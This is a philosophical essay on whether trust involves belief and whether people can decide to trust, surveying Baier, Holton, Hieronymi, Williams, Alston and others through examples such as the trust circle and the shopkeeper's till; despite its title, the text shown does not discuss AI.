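# Trust, belief and the will: why trust cannot simply be chosen, and what this means for relying on AI

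## What trust, reliance and belief are

Trust is an attitude that people take towards those they depend on. Parents trust a babysitter with their children, passengers trust a pilot, and someone lost in a foreign city trusts a stranger to give the right directions. Psychologists, sociologists and lawyers had already written about trust when Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), found little more than hints of a general account in the great moral philosophers. Philosophers have since filled part of that gap, and much of their debate is about what kind of mental state trust is.

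In particular, they disagree about whether trusting someone involves believing something about them. Trust resembles belief in that wanting to trust someone is not enough to make you trust them, which is why people say "I wish I could trust you". Yet people also talk of deciding to trust, and of trusting a friend despite the evidence, and neither sounds much like belief. Stating the disagreement exactly requires distinguishing a few terms that people often use interchangeably.

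### Trusting someone to do something

In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, someone going on holiday trusts her neighbour to water the plants but not to look after her daughter. Whether she trusts him depends on the task, so most philosophers treat trust as a relation with three parts: the person who trusts (the truster), the person she trusts (the trustee), and what she trusts him to do.

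Baier fills the third place slightly differently. In her version, A trusts B with C, where C is something A values and leaves in B's care. This makes clear that a trustee usually has some discretion, within limits. A babysitter who paints the nursery purple because she thinks it would look better has overstepped what the parents entrusted to her, even if she meant well. *The Reasons of Trust* (Hieronymi 2008) uses the form that has become standard, in which A trusts B to do something.

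People also say that they trust someone without having a task in mind, and some philosophers think this plain trust is more basic than trusting someone to do a particular thing. An infant trusts its mother without thinking about what she is supposed to do. Hardly anyone would explain loving a person as loving them for this or that, which suggests that trust need not be explained that way either. Baier conceded part of the point, since there are people we would not trust with anything, and we don't decide this by considering our possessions one at a time. The puzzles below concern a particular person and a particular task, and they arise whichever form of trust is more basic.

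### Reliance, and the test of betrayal

To rely on something happening is to make plans on the supposition that it will happen, a definition Hieronymi takes from the philosopher Richard Holton. People rely on a chair to hold them every time they sit down. They can rely on something without being certain of it. A walker who leaves her coat at home is relying on the weather to stay dry, even if she has noticed the clouds.

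Most philosophers think that trusting someone involves relying on them, but much reliance involves no trust. Baier's example is Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been late and annoyed, but he would not have wronged them. On Baier's test, people who trust "can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed", while people who merely rely can only be disappointed when things go badly.

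A pair of cases from the philosopher Katherine Hawley, retold in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows how little can separate reliance from trust. In the first, a woman always brings too much lunch to work because she misjudges quantities, and a colleague has come to rely on eating her leftovers. If there are none one day, he goes hungry and has nobody to blame. In the second, the two enjoy eating together, she has told him what she plans to bring tomorrow, and he has said how much he is looking forward to it. If she then brings nothing, he can reasonably feel let down and expect an apology. He relies on her for lunch in both cases, but he trusts her to bring it only in the second, where they have an understanding.

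People can also keep relying on something after they stop trusting it. Baier describes a shop where somebody has deliberately poisoned food on the shelves. The customers may have nowhere else to buy food, so they keep buying it there and count on the new security guard to frighten off the poisoner.

Few people would say that a friend who forgot to post a letter had betrayed them, so Hieronymi uses "betrayal" in a slightly technical sense that also covers small lapses. She takes the test to be about the concept of trust rather than anyone's psychology. On her view, someone who shrugs off every broken promise may still have trusted the people who made them, as long as there was something to betray.

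Philosophers disagree about what distinguishes trust from mere reliance. Baier argues that the truster depends on the other person's goodwill, Hawley that the trustee has made a commitment, and Holton that the truster takes up a "participant stance", treating the other as a responsible person whom one may come to resent or thank. Others use the word "trust" more broadly. Paul Faulkner allows a "predictive" trust, which is just reliance together with the belief that the person will do the thing, alongside an "affective" trust that is open to betrayal. On what Karen Jones calls risk-assessment views, people trust whenever they rely on someone because the risk seems low. These views imply that Kant's neighbours trusted him to get up, since they ran almost no risk in setting their day by him, but that seems wrong.

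### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude of the truster, whereas trustworthiness is a property of the trustee. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* gives competence and willingness as clear requirements for trustworthiness. A trustworthy plumber, for example, knows how to mend the boiler and will do it. Trust and trustworthiness can each exist without the other. A trustworthy plumber who has just moved to town may have no customers who trust him yet, and many people can trust a charming fraud.

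Because of this gap, trust can go well or badly in more than one way. The encyclopedia calls trust "well-grounded" when the trustee is trustworthy, and "justified" when it is rational, for instance because the truster has good evidence. An employer who leaves the till to a cashier who has been honest for twenty years is justified in trusting her, even if she starts stealing that month. Distrust is more than a lack of trust, since someone who has never met the cashier neither trusts nor distrusts her.

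### Belief, degrees of belief and acceptance

To believe something is to take it to be true, as most people believe that the shops will open tomorrow. Outright belief of this kind is all or nothing, but confidence comes in degrees, which philosophers call credences and measure on a scale from 0 to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Voluntarism* (2024) gives the example of a person who believes both that one and one make two, with a credence of 1, and that it will rain tomorrow, with a credence of 0.85. She believes it will rain without being certain. Someone who thinks her neighbour is about as likely as not to remember the plants is in doubt, and believes neither that he will remember them nor that he won't.

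Acceptance is different from belief. A person accepts a proposition when she adopts a policy of treating it as true in some context, whether or not she believes it. The treasurer of a sports club may budget as though the council will refuse its grant, because the club could not survive wrongly counting on the money, and tell a friend the same evening that she expects the grant to come through. She can do both without being confused or lying. Keren observes in *Trust and Belief* that what a person accepts can vary with the context in a way that what she believes does not. Acceptance is also close to reliance. The holidaymaker who packs her bags is treating it as true, for that purpose, that her plants will be looked after, and she can do so while doubting it.

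Accounts of trust fall into two main camps, doxastic and non-doxastic. "Doxastic" comes from the Greek word for opinion, and on a doxastic account, trusting someone entails a belief about them. Keren mentions two candidates for this belief: that the trustee is trustworthy, or that she will actually do what she is trusted to do. The holidaymaker could hold the second belief without the first if she is sure her neighbour will water the plants only because his wife will make him. On a non-doxastic account, someone can trust without either belief. Trust instead involves something such as a feeling of optimism about the other person or a readiness to rely on them from the participant stance.

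The two sides disagree about less than their labels suggest. Keren, who defends a doxastic account, claims that trust requires a belief, but not that trust is only a belief. His opponents can accept that people who trust usually have the belief, but they deny that trust always requires it. One genuine case of trust without the belief would refute the doxastic account, which is why much of the literature debates single examples and whether "trust" is the right word for them.

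### What people can bring about by deciding

Direct voluntary control is the ability to bring something about just by deciding to, as most people can when they picture a pine tree. Indirect control works through other actions. People have at best indirect control over their blood pressure. To lower it, they have to change what they eat and walk regularly for months, and even then it may not work.

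The philosopher William Alston, whose classification the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy follows, divides indirect control further. The easiest cases are like switching on a light, which anyone can do at once if the wiring works. Some beliefs are like this. A reader who wants a true belief about the first word on page 3 of a book in her hands can open it and look. Other beliefs change only over a long time, as a person seeks out different evidence, reading and company. At the far end are changes that nobody was aiming at, as when someone spends more time with relatives with different politics and finds a year later that her own views have shifted.

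Philosophers agree that people have some indirect control over what they believe. Whether people ever have direct control is controversial, and most contemporary authors think they do not. Acceptance, by contrast, is an action or something very like one, so deciding to accept something is normally enough. The treasurer can decide on the spot to budget without the grant.

Baier thought that people generally cannot trust at will. On her view, most adults cannot simply accept the invitation "Trust me!", because either they trust the speaker already or they will want to know why they should. She allowed one exception, the promise, which she regarded as a social invention that lets people choose to accept an offer of trust for a limited time and on a limited matter. Reliance looks different, since people rely on things for practical reasons all the time, including on shops they no longer trust.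 *Trust, Reliance and the Participant Stance* begins from this contrast. If people can rely for practical reasons but cannot trust for them, it is hard to see how trust could involve reliance.

### Two puzzles about trust

The first puzzle consists of three claims. Each is plausible by itself, but they cannot all be true.

1. Trusting someone to do something involves believing that they will do it.
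2. Nobody can believe something merely because believing it would be useful.
3. People sometimes decide to trust someone because trusting them would be useful.

One reason to think that trust involves belief is that it would be very odd to say "I trust him to pay me back, but I don't think he will". It also seems that people cannot believe something just because believing it would be useful. A holidaymaker would have a more restful fortnight if she believed that her neighbour was watering the plants, but that is no sign that he is watering them, and she cannot make herself believe it for that reason. Hieronymi lists the sorts of reasons people give for deciding to trust someone: to build up a relationship, to strengthen the other person's self-esteem, to avoid hurting their feelings, or because a parent or teacher ought to.

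The clash arises only if the holidaymaker does not already believe that her neighbour is dependable, and comes to trust him because trusting him is useful. If trust involves belief, she has then come to believe something because it was useful to believe it, which the second claim rules out. There is no clash if she already believes that he is dependable and hands him the keys because it is useful to have someone water the plants.

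Holton and other defenders of non-doxastic accounts deny that trust involves belief. They say people can and do decide to trust, because the decision does not require them to believe anything new. Hieronymi holds that trust does involve belief, and she denies that people can decide to trust fully. She grants that they can decide to put something in another person's hands while doubting that the person will come through. Ordinary speech calls this trusting, but she calls it "entrusting" and considers it less than full trust.

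One could also give up the remaining claim and say that people can believe things merely because doing so is useful. Few people accept this. Doxastic voluntarists, who hold that at least some beliefs are under voluntary control, are the most likely to, but not all of them do. A voluntarist may hold only that people can choose what to believe when the evidence is ambiguous, and that they base this choice on the evidence they have rather than merely on what is useful to believe.

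The second puzzle is that trust responds to evidence differently than belief does. A belief ought to change with the evidence, and a person who reviews good grounds for a belief will normally hold it more firmly afterwards. But someone who trusts a friend tends to dismiss accusations against her without weighing them, and closely examining the reasons for trusting her may weaken the trust, even when the reasons are good.

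## Why belief cannot be adopted at will

The first puzzle relies on the claim that nobody can believe something merely because believing it would be useful. Most philosophers accept this, but they disagree about why it is true. David Hume thought it was simply a fact about human minds. He observed that people can picture a man's head on a horse's body but cannot make themselves believe that such an animal ever existed. *Deciding to Believe Without Self-Deception* explains that, on Hume's view, beliefs are like hiccups, which people can't control at will either. Bernard Williams argued that no mind could believe things at will, because a state that someone could produce at will would not be a belief.

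If Hume is right, a few unusual people might be able to believe what they like, and they could perhaps decide to trust even if trust includes a belief. On Williams's view, no such people could exist.

### Trying to believe for a reward

Alston is the best-known defender of the view that the obstacle is psychological. Some philosophers think that people have duties about what to believe. Alston replied that people can only have duties about things they control, and that they do not control their beliefs well enough.

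To show this, Alston asks his readers to try to believe, right now, that the United States is still a British colony. To give them a motive, he asks them to suppose that someone has offered them $500 million for succeeding, and that they care much more about the money than the truth. Alston is sure that he could not do it, and he doubts that anyone else could.

The argument is that if people could believe things just by deciding to, they could believe this claim when they had a strong enough motive. But they find that they cannot, however much money they are offered, so people cannot believe things just by deciding to.

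Alston's example is an obvious falsehood, and perhaps his readers cannot believe it only because the evidence against it is overwhelming. An earlier example from the philosopher Edwin Curley avoids this problem. He asked whether it had rained on Jupiter three hours before, a question on which hardly anyone has evidence. He could not make himself believe either answer, and he expected his readers to fail too. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, critics can reply that this shows only that some beliefs are beyond people's control. Voluntarists claim only that some beliefs are within people's control, so they can accept both examples.

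Sharon Ryan objects that people can have control over something even if they could not do it for a reward. She imagines driving past a mother and child walking along the road. She could not run them over for a million dollars, yet she drives on freely. Her inability seems different from that of Alston's readers, though. Ryan cannot run them over because the idea appals her, and if she somehow came to want to, she would only have to turn the wheel. Alston's readers already want to believe that the United States is a colony, because they want the money, but they still cannot believe it.

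A more serious weakness is that the argument relies on what people notice about their own minds, and their reports differ. The fourteenth-century friar Robert Holcot wrote that anyone can tell from experience that he cannot settle an open question by an act of will. Descartes also appealed to experience but concluded that people have voluntary control over every belief that is not completely certain.

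Experiments have not settled the matter either. In a study described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Turri, Rose and Buckwalter gave people short stories about characters forming beliefs, and most agreed that the characters could choose what to believe. But Nottelmann, Booth and Lomholt later found that people call a belief "chosen" even when someone has plainly acquired it by indirect means, so such answers are weak evidence about direct control. Cusimano and Goodwin found that people attribute more control over beliefs to others than to themselves. This fits Alston's report fairly well, since people can try his experiment only on their own minds.

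### Williams's argument

Even if everyone who tried Alston's experiment failed, that would not explain why they failed. Williams tried to explain it in his essay *Deciding to Believe*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls his argument the classic one, and it runs roughly as follows.

1. Anyone who could acquire a belief at will could acquire it whether or not it was true.
2. She would know that she had this power.
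3. To believe something is to take it to be true.
4. So if she knowingly produced a state in herself without regard to the truth, she could not afterwards regard that state as a belief.
5. Each time she used her power, she would therefore have to think that she had not acquired a belief.
6. But someone who has to think this about every attempt cannot know that she has the power, which contradicts step 2.

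Suppose the holidaymaker tries to make herself believe that her neighbour is watering the plants. If she succeeds, she knows that she would have ended up in the same state of mind even if he had forgotten them. She can hardly treat that state of mind as evidence about the plants, so she is no more likely than before to think they are fine.

Many philosophers accept Williams's step 3, but few think the argument works as it stands. Barbara Winters rejects step 2, because people can have abilities they don't know about. Other critics reject step 4. They suggest that someone might acquire a belief at will and then find evidence conclusive that had seemed weak before. She could then regard her state as a belief while remembering that she acquired it at will.

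Jonathan Bennett invented a community, the Credamites, to show that people could know they had the power to believe at will without being able to identify the beliefs they had used it on. When a Credamite thinks it would be good to believe something, he can sometimes will himself to find it more probable, and he then forgets that he did so. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds the case of a seriously ill Credamite whose chances will improve if she believes she will recover. She wills herself to believe it and forgets doing so, and from then on it seems to her like any other belief.

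Winters proposed a more modest thesis in place of Williams's. She says nobody can think that they believe something while also thinking that the belief arose, and persists, in a way unconnected with its truth. The Credamites are no counterexample, because they forget how their beliefs arose. But the thesis is still a problem for the holidaymaker, who knows that she wants the belief for the sake of a restful fortnight. She cannot keep it unless she forgets this or comes across evidence for it.

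Williams had another argument, which covers only beliefs about things people perceive. A woman believes that her office walls are white because they are white and her eyes are working. A belief she produced at will would have no such regular connection with her surroundings. Critics reply that perceptual beliefs are often false anyway, as when a square tower looks round from a distance. The argument also matters less for trust, since people seldom perceive that someone will keep his word and have to predict it instead.

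### Belief as the answer to a question

Hieronymi argues from the idea that believing something involves settling a question, not from what the believer knows about her own powers. Someone who believes that her neighbour will water the plants has answered yes to the question of whether he will. Her reasons for believing it are the considerations she thought relevant to that question, such as that he watered them last year.

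Believing that the neighbour will water the plants would give the holidaymaker a restful fortnight. That benefit is a different sort of reason for the belief, because it isn't evidence that the neighbour will water them.

Unlike believing something, deciding to act settles the question of whether to do it. When someone decides whether to phone her neighbour, anything that makes the call worthwhile bears on that question, including an offer of money, so people can act for a reward. Hieronymi counts something as voluntary if people can do it immediately for practical reasons of this sort. Believing something voluntarily would therefore mean settling whether it is true for reasons that the believer herself does not take to bear on its truth, which Hieronymi thinks is impossible.

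The Credamites are less of a problem for Hieronymi than for Williams. Once the sick Credamite has forgotten what she did, her reason for believing that she will recover is that the evidence seems to her to favour it. The benefit to her health may have caused the belief, but it is not her reason for it. Hieronymi could therefore say that the Credamite produced the belief by doing something to herself, much as she might have by taking a pill.

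Kieran Setiya objects that the argument proves too much, because it would imply that people cannot voluntarily intend to form a belief either, and one would expect intentions to be voluntary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hieronymi agrees that her view implies this and thinks it is true. An example makes her answer seem less strange. Suppose someone will pay you tonight for intending to swim in a freezing sea tomorrow, whether or not you then swim. You have a good reason to want the intention but no reason to swim, and it is hard to see how you could intend to swim when you know you will have no reason to do it.

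Anthony Booth prefers a psychological explanation. He argues that if people cannot believe at will, they cannot suspend judgement at will either, and that the conceptual arguments do not apply to suspending judgement. It would be odd if the two inabilities had quite different explanations, so he concludes that both are just limits of human psychology. But Hieronymi's approach might cover both cases. People normally suspend judgement because the evidence seems too weak, and offering them a reward for doing so does not weaken the evidence.

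### Defences of voluntarism

Voluntarists often appeal to cases in which the evidence is inconclusive. Carl Ginet describes a car trip on which his wife asks, fifty miles from home, whether he locked the front door. He seems to remember locking it, but not clearly, and turning back would be a great nuisance. He decides to believe that he locked it and drives on. In another case, Sue has asked Sam to bring home a book she needs for tomorrow's lecture. Sam occasionally forgets such things. Since wondering about it would make her anxious all day, she decides to believe that he will remember.

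Ginet thinks that people decide to believe something when they stake something on its truth, as Sue does by not reminding Sam. But people can also stake something on a claim they merely accept. The treasurer who leaves the council's grant out of her budget is staking something on the grant being refused, even though she expects to get it. Perhaps Sue has only decided to act as though Sam will remember, and to stop thinking about it. Suppose a colleague who also needs the book asks her how likely he is to bring it. If she answers "quite likely, but he does forget things", her decision has changed her plans and perhaps her mood, but she is no more certain that he will bring the book.

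Blake Roeber's example is harder to explain in this way, because nobody in it has anything at stake. Someone is walking towards a road sign. From far away it is a blur, and she should have no opinion about what it says. From two feet away she should believe that it says "Exit 15". Roeber argues that somewhere in between, her evidence supports believing and withholding judgement equally well, and that she can then choose either. Kurt Sylvan denies that there are any such points. Roeber replies that this would make her choice irrational but not impossible, because she needs only to think that her evidence allows either response.

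Conor McHugh does not think that beliefs are voluntary in the way actions are, but he argues that practical considerations can be among a person's reasons for believing something when the evidence permits the belief without compelling it. If he is right, the claim that usefulness can never be a reason for belief needs a narrow exception, because usefulness can tip the balance when the evidence already permits the belief.

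Beliefs that make themselves true may be another exception. Rik Peels imagines a scientist, Dr Transparent, who can read minds perfectly and promises you $10 if you come to believe within a minute that you will receive $10. You would profit from the belief, and you know that it would be true if you formed it. If someone offered you money to believe that America is British, the belief would be profitable but still false. Cases like Peels's are rare, although trusting someone can sometimes make him more likely to do what you trust him to do.

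Matthias Steup defends voluntarism without appealing to special cases. He starts from compatibilism, the view that people can act freely even if earlier causes determine everything they do. Many compatibilists think an action is free if it responds to the person's reasons in the right way. Steup points out that beliefs respond to reasons too. On his view, a juror who weighs the evidence and concludes that the defendant is guilty believes this freely, even if she could not have reached any other verdict. He thinks it is mere prejudice to say that responding to practical reasons makes people free but responding to evidence does not.

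Peels objects that this sort of freedom is not enough to make people responsible for their beliefs. We would not blame someone for her mistakes if her beliefs responded to the evidence she had, but she could never look for more evidence or learn to think more carefully. Whoever is right about responsibility, Steup's view does not imply that people can believe something because it would be useful. On his account, the juror is free because she follows the evidence, so a bribe would not enable her to believe that the defendant was innocent.

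### The keys and the stranger

Suppose someone offers a woman £1,000 to trust a stranger with her house keys by noon. The money is a good reason to hand over the keys, especially if there is little in the house worth stealing. But she probably cannot become confident that he won't rob her, because the money has nothing to do with whether he is honest. She may well hand over the keys and still doubt him as much as she did before the offer.

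Threatening her would work no better. Locke used this point to argue for religious toleration. A ruler can enforce laws about what people do, but he cannot force them to believe something, because they cannot choose what they believe.

The exceptions that voluntarists defend could help her only if she knew more about the stranger. If she learned that he was a locksmith whom two of her neighbours had used without trouble, she might think it reasonable either to be confident in him or to reserve judgement, and perhaps the £1,000 could then determine which she did.

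Whether she has earned the money by handing over the keys depends on what trust is. If trusting the stranger includes believing that he will not rob her, she has not trusted him yet. If Holton is right that people can trust without believing this, she may have trusted him already.

### Baier's "Trust me!"

The woman would be in much the same position if the stranger simply said "Trust me!" Baier thought that most people cannot accept this invitation at will. She wrote that the proper reply from someone who does not yet trust the speaker is "Why should and how can I, until I have cause to?"

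Philosophers have read this remark in two ways. Holton takes Baier to mean that people can never decide to trust. Carolyn McLeod, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on trust, thinks Baier meant only that people cannot decide to trust merely because they want to. She points out that Baier was asking whether people can trust "simply because of encouragement to trust". McLeod takes the missing "cause" to be some evidence that the speaker is or could be trustworthy. She says people who have such evidence can presumably use it to decide whether to trust.

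The disagreement would matter if the stranger produced references. On Holton's reading of Baier, good references might lead the woman to trust him, but she would not be deciding to. On McLeod's reading, she could study them and then decide whether to trust him. McLeod's reading explains why Baier wrote "simply". But Baier's remark does not strictly imply that someone with evidence can decide whether to trust, since the evidence might just produce trust, as it usually produces belief. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Trust*, McLeod adds that the evidence could be slight, as it is when people trust someone in the hope of making him more trustworthy.

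Edward Hinchman argues in *Trust and Will* that people need even less, and can trust at will without any evidence that the other person is trustworthy, provided they have no significant evidence that he isn't. His main example is trust in oneself. Someone who decides in the morning to do something usually does it in the afternoon without first checking whether her judgement is reliable. She would reconsider if she found good evidence that it was unreliable, and Hinchman thinks this readiness is enough to make her trust more than a leap of faith.

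This is a plausible description of how people treat their own decisions, but it seems to make trusting strangers too easy. The woman has no evidence against the man who wants her keys, but only because she has no evidence about him at all. If having no evidence against someone were enough, she could trust any number of unknown people for £1,000 each. Hinchman could reply that an offer to pay someone for trusting a stranger is itself suspicious. That may be so, but the woman's difficulty would remain even if she knew that the offer came from harmless psychologists who had picked the man at random.

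### Cultivating trust

People who cannot trust at will can still become more trusting indirectly. Pascal advised people who wanted to believe in God, but could not, to attend mass and take holy water in the hope that belief would follow. Someone who wants to trust a new colleague can ask him for small favours and pay attention when he does them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, people can cultivate trust by putting themselves in a position to notice evidence of trustworthiness, and this should work whether trust is a belief or an emotion.

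The woman with the keys could spend the morning phoning people who know the stranger, and the £1,000 would be a good reason to do so. But she would not control what she heard. If his last landlord told her that he had stolen the furniture, she would trust him less than she did before she called.

Institutions also try to cultivate trust. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on trust describes a hypothetical campaign in which the medical profession repeatedly tells the public that most doctors care about their patients. After hearing this often enough, many people might find it hard not to trust doctors. The campaign might work very differently on Black Americans, who know that the profession has a history of exploiting and seriously harming Black people. Directing people's attention this way can also produce trust that the evidence does not justify, so whether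 the campaign is a good idea depends on whether the doctors deserve that trust.

Trust usually takes longer to rebuild than to lose. Suppose a man discovers that his business partner has been lying to him about money. The partner apologises, and the man wants to trust him again because he values the friendship and the business. Valuing them is not evidence that the partner will be honest next time. The apology may be some evidence, but dishonest people apologise too. One serious lie shows that the partner is willing to lie. Even a liar keeps honest accounts most of the time, so one honest set shows very little, and it may take years of them to outweigh the lie. If, to protect himself, the man stops letting his partner handle the money, he will have fewer chances to find out whether his partner has changed.

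Trauma can damage a person's trust even in people who have done nothing wrong. A woman who has been raped may lose much of her sense that the world is a safe place with caring people in it. She may badly want that sense back, but she cannot restore it by deciding to, and no single person's kindness can show that people in general are safe. It may also be imprudent for her to try to regain that trust if she lives in a society that effectively condones rape, as the older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out.

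## Whether a person can decide to trust

Baier thought that most adults cannot accept the invitation "Trust me!" at will. Richard Holton disagrees. In *Deciding to Trust, Coming to Believe* (1994), he argues that people can sometimes decide to trust someone, even without believing that the person will do what they are trusted to do.

### The circle and the till

Holton's first example is the trust circle, an exercise from drama classes. A student stands in the middle with her eyes closed while her classmates spin her round until she loses her bearings. She then falls backwards, keeping her arms down and her knees straight, and they catch her. Holton says that the moment just before the fall, when she considers whether to let go, feels like deciding whether to trust. He thinks that she really is deciding, and that she can decide to trust her classmates even if she is very unsure that they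 will catch her.

In Holton's other example, a shopkeeper learns that the man he has just hired has a conviction for petty theft, and wonders whether to trust him with the till. The shopkeeper may have no idea whether the man is honest now, but may think that trusting him is the best way to bring him back into the moral community, or simply that this is how one should treat an employee. Holton thinks the shopkeeper can decide to trust the man for either reason. Neither reason is evidence that the man won't steal, so if trusting him included believing that he wouldn't, these reasons could not lead the shopkeeper to trust him.

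One might object that the student is deciding only whether to fall, and the shopkeeper only whether to hand over the till. People also hesitate before stepping onto a frozen pond, but they aren't deciding whether to trust the ice as they would trust a friend. So Holton has to explain how falling into classmates' arms differs from stepping onto ice.

### Reliance from the participant stance

His explanation uses an idea from P. F. Strawson's essay *Freedom and Resentment* (1962). If someone treads on your hand, it may hurt just as much whether he did it by accident or out of contempt, but you will normally resent it only if he meant it or didn't care. Resentment is a response to the attitude another person has shown towards you. Strawson called such responses "reactive attitudes", which include gratitude, forgiveness and hurt feelings. People have these attitudes towards those they regard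 as responsible for what they do. They can also see someone in a more detached way, as a person to manage or treat. A nurse who sees a delirious patient this way won't resent it when he swears at her.

On Holton's account, to trust someone to do something is to rely on them to do it from the participant stance, from which reactive attitudes such as gratitude and feelings of betrayal make sense. A student who lets herself fall, trusting her classmates to catch her, is ready to feel betrayed if they step back and perhaps grateful if they catch her. A walker who relies on ice to hold him may be frightened if it cracks, but he has no reason to feel betrayed by it. Holton also uses the stance to explain why a trickster doesn't trust his victim. The trickster may rely on her to turn up with the money and will be annoyed if she stays at home, but he can hardly feel betrayed.

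Neither part of this account is a belief that the other person will do what they are trusted to do. Relying on someone means planning around what they will do, and people can plan this way for practical reasons even when they are unsure it will happen. The student presumably already sees her classmates as responsible people, so she only has to decide whether to rely on them.

Some philosophers, including McLeod and Hawley, think that reliance from this stance is not enough for trust (Dormandy 2020, *Introduction*). In Hawley's lunch example, a man who lives on his colleague's leftovers relies on her, and he surely regards her as a responsible person, since he would resent it if she insulted him. Yet he does not trust her to bring too much food. Holton can reply that the man isn't ready to feel betrayed about the lunch in particular. That seems right, but it doesn't explain why he shouldn't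 be. Hawley's answer is that the colleague never committed herself to feeding him. Holton could add a commitment to his account and still hold that people can decide to trust, because the commitment would be the colleague's and the man would not have to believe that she will keep it.

Holton also describes a woman rock climbing with a friend. She can steady herself by taking either his hand or a rope, and she thinks the two are equally reliable. She may still have a reason to take his hand, because doing so means trusting him and moves their relationship forward a little. Even if he would not be hurt by her choosing the rope, she may simply value trusting him.

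The climber's choice of her friend's hand over the rope is a persuasive example of trusting for a practical reason, since the evidence favours neither. But she thinks the hand is reliable, so she already believes her friend will hold her. Someone who thinks trust requires belief can say that she trusted him before she reached out, and that she chose the hand to act on that trust. To show that trust doesn't require belief, Holton needs the examples of the student and the shopkeeper, who are in doubt.

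### What nobody can decide

Holton does not think people can trust just anyone. The student can trust her classmates to catch her without believing that they will, but not if she believes they will let her drop. He argues that relying on someone means planning on what they will do, and that a person's plans have to be consistent with her beliefs. Someone who believes the butcher is shut today can't plan a dinner around the meat she will buy there. She might walk past in case she is wrong, but she will need another plan for dinner. Similarly, a person who believes someone will fail her cannot rely on them, and so cannot trust them. If she is only unsure, she has no belief that conflicts with the plan.

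The shopkeeper can therefore trust his new employee if he has an open mind about him. If he is convinced that the man will steal, he can still leave him alone with the till, perhaps as a test, but he will be planning for a loss.

Dormandy considers a case that seems to go beyond this limit. She distinguishes expecting that someone will do something from expecting it of them. A woman may expect of her partner that he will wash up tonight, because it is his turn, and also expect that he will forget. Dormandy then imagines a woman dangling from a cliff. Only her bitterest enemy can pull her up. The woman thinks he will probably let her fall, but she reaches for his hand, hoping that he will respond to her plight, or at least to what anyone would expect of him. Because the woman holds him to a norm, Dormandy does not think this is mere reliance, but she leaves open whether it is trust.

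Holton could say that the woman is not even relying on her enemy. She will die if she does nothing, so she has good reason to reach for his hand however unlikely he is to help, and she need not suppose that he will. A better test would be whether she would let go of a firm root to take his hand. If she believed he would drop her, it is hard to see how she could plan to get up the cliff by taking it.

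Holton also accepts that nobody can choose to have a trusting relationship. Such a relationship involves two people and usually takes a long time to develop. Old friends seldom weigh up whether to trust each other, and someone who had to decide each time would not yet have a trusting relationship. But a person can decide to trust someone on a particular occasion, as the climber does, and a relationship may grow out of many such occasions. Baier's remark is more plausible about relationships than about single occasions.

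### Two ways of falling

Hieronymi agrees with Holton that trust involves reliance from the participant stance, and that the student may, in a reasonable sense, decide to trust. But she thinks two different things can happen just before the fall.

The student may ask herself whether she trusts these people and conclude that she does. To reach that conclusion, she makes up her mind about whether they will catch her. She can do this on the spot, but not just because trusting them would be good for the class. She might consider that they are sensible people who seem to be paying attention, come to believe that they will catch her, and let herself fall. Hieronymi calls this full-fledged trust.

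The student may instead be unable to come to a view about whether her classmates will catch her. She has to decide whether to fall anyway. She may do it because the class needs the exercise to work, or because the others would feel hurt if she refused. Hieronymi calls these "backstop" reasons. They can lead a person to act despite her doubt. If the student falls because of such reasons, she entrusts her body to her classmates, but Hieronymi thinks that this is less than full-fledged trust.

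Both students may be frightened. The confident student thinks her fear is irrational, like a fear of the dark in a house she knows to be safe, and she can try to calm herself by remembering that people always catch each other in this game. The doubtful student's fear fits her own view of the situation, so she cannot dismiss it as irrational. She can only tell herself that the fall is worth the risk. Hieronymi admits that there may be no sharp line between the two states and that it may be hard to tell which one someone is in. But the difference in how each student can respond to her fear is a good reason to think that the states are different, even though both students fall in the same way.

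Hieronymi uses the example of a dinner appointment to show that the doubtful student trusts less. A man and a woman agree one morning to meet at a restaurant that evening. Later, she learns that all his friends are going to another restaurant, his favourite, that night to celebrate a surprise promotion. She no longer knows whether he will come, but she decides to go and wait for him. When he arrives, she tells him how she overcame her doubts. Her doubt bothers him more than her decision impresses him, and he could fairly complain that she didn't trust him. Yet on Holton's account she did trust him, because she relied on him and would have felt betrayed if he hadn't come.

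Hieronymi grants that the woman was more trusting than someone who would have stayed at home. She also considers a version in which the man has stood the woman up several times before, and we would be inclined to say that she decided to trust him. This is awkward for Hieronymi, because the woman may be in just as much doubt in both versions. If her doubt shows a lack of trust in the first, it should also show a lack of trust in the second. Hieronymi accepts this, and replies that we call it trust in the second version because the man cannot reasonably expect anything more. We can still imagine what it would be like for the woman to trust him fully, and we usually regret whatever makes full trust inappropriate, here his record.

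### How much someone trusts

Suppose a woman gives her life savings to a cousin she has little confidence in. She seems to trust him a great deal, because she would suffer a terrible betrayal if he ran off with the money, but she also seems hardly to trust him at all. Hieronymi thinks there is some truth in both descriptions, because people use the word "trust" in two ways. On what she calls the more liberal notion, people trust to the extent that they risk betrayal. On the "purist's" notion, which she prefers, they trust someone to do something only to the extent that they believe, in a trusting way, that the person will do it.

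Hieronymi argues for the purist's notion mainly by comparing two people who each tell a friend the same secret. One is sure the friend will keep it. The other has doubts but tells him anyway, perhaps because she thinks friends should trust one another. Hieronymi supposes that in both cases the friend thinks he is fully trusted and tells other people in the same circumstances and for the same reasons, so that he does equal wrong. The confident teller has lost her faith in him as well as her secret. The doubtful one can console herself that she never fully believed he would keep it and that she decided to take the risk. Hieronymi concludes that the confident teller was open to a greater betrayal because she trusted more.

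Perhaps the confident teller is only more shocked. The friend did the same thing to both women, and a person who expects little of her friends will be less upset when they wrong her, even if they wrong her just as much. Hieronymi says the link between trust and betrayal is about the concept of trust rather than anyone's psychology, so she needs more than a difference in how upset the two women are.

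Her argument is stronger when she considers how the friend would feel if he kept the secret and then learned about the teller's doubts. He might feel somewhat distrusted, and if he thought the doubts unreasonable, he might resent the teller's high-handed attempt to build trust or do her duty as a friend. These feelings would be strange if the teller had already trusted him completely by deciding to take the risk.

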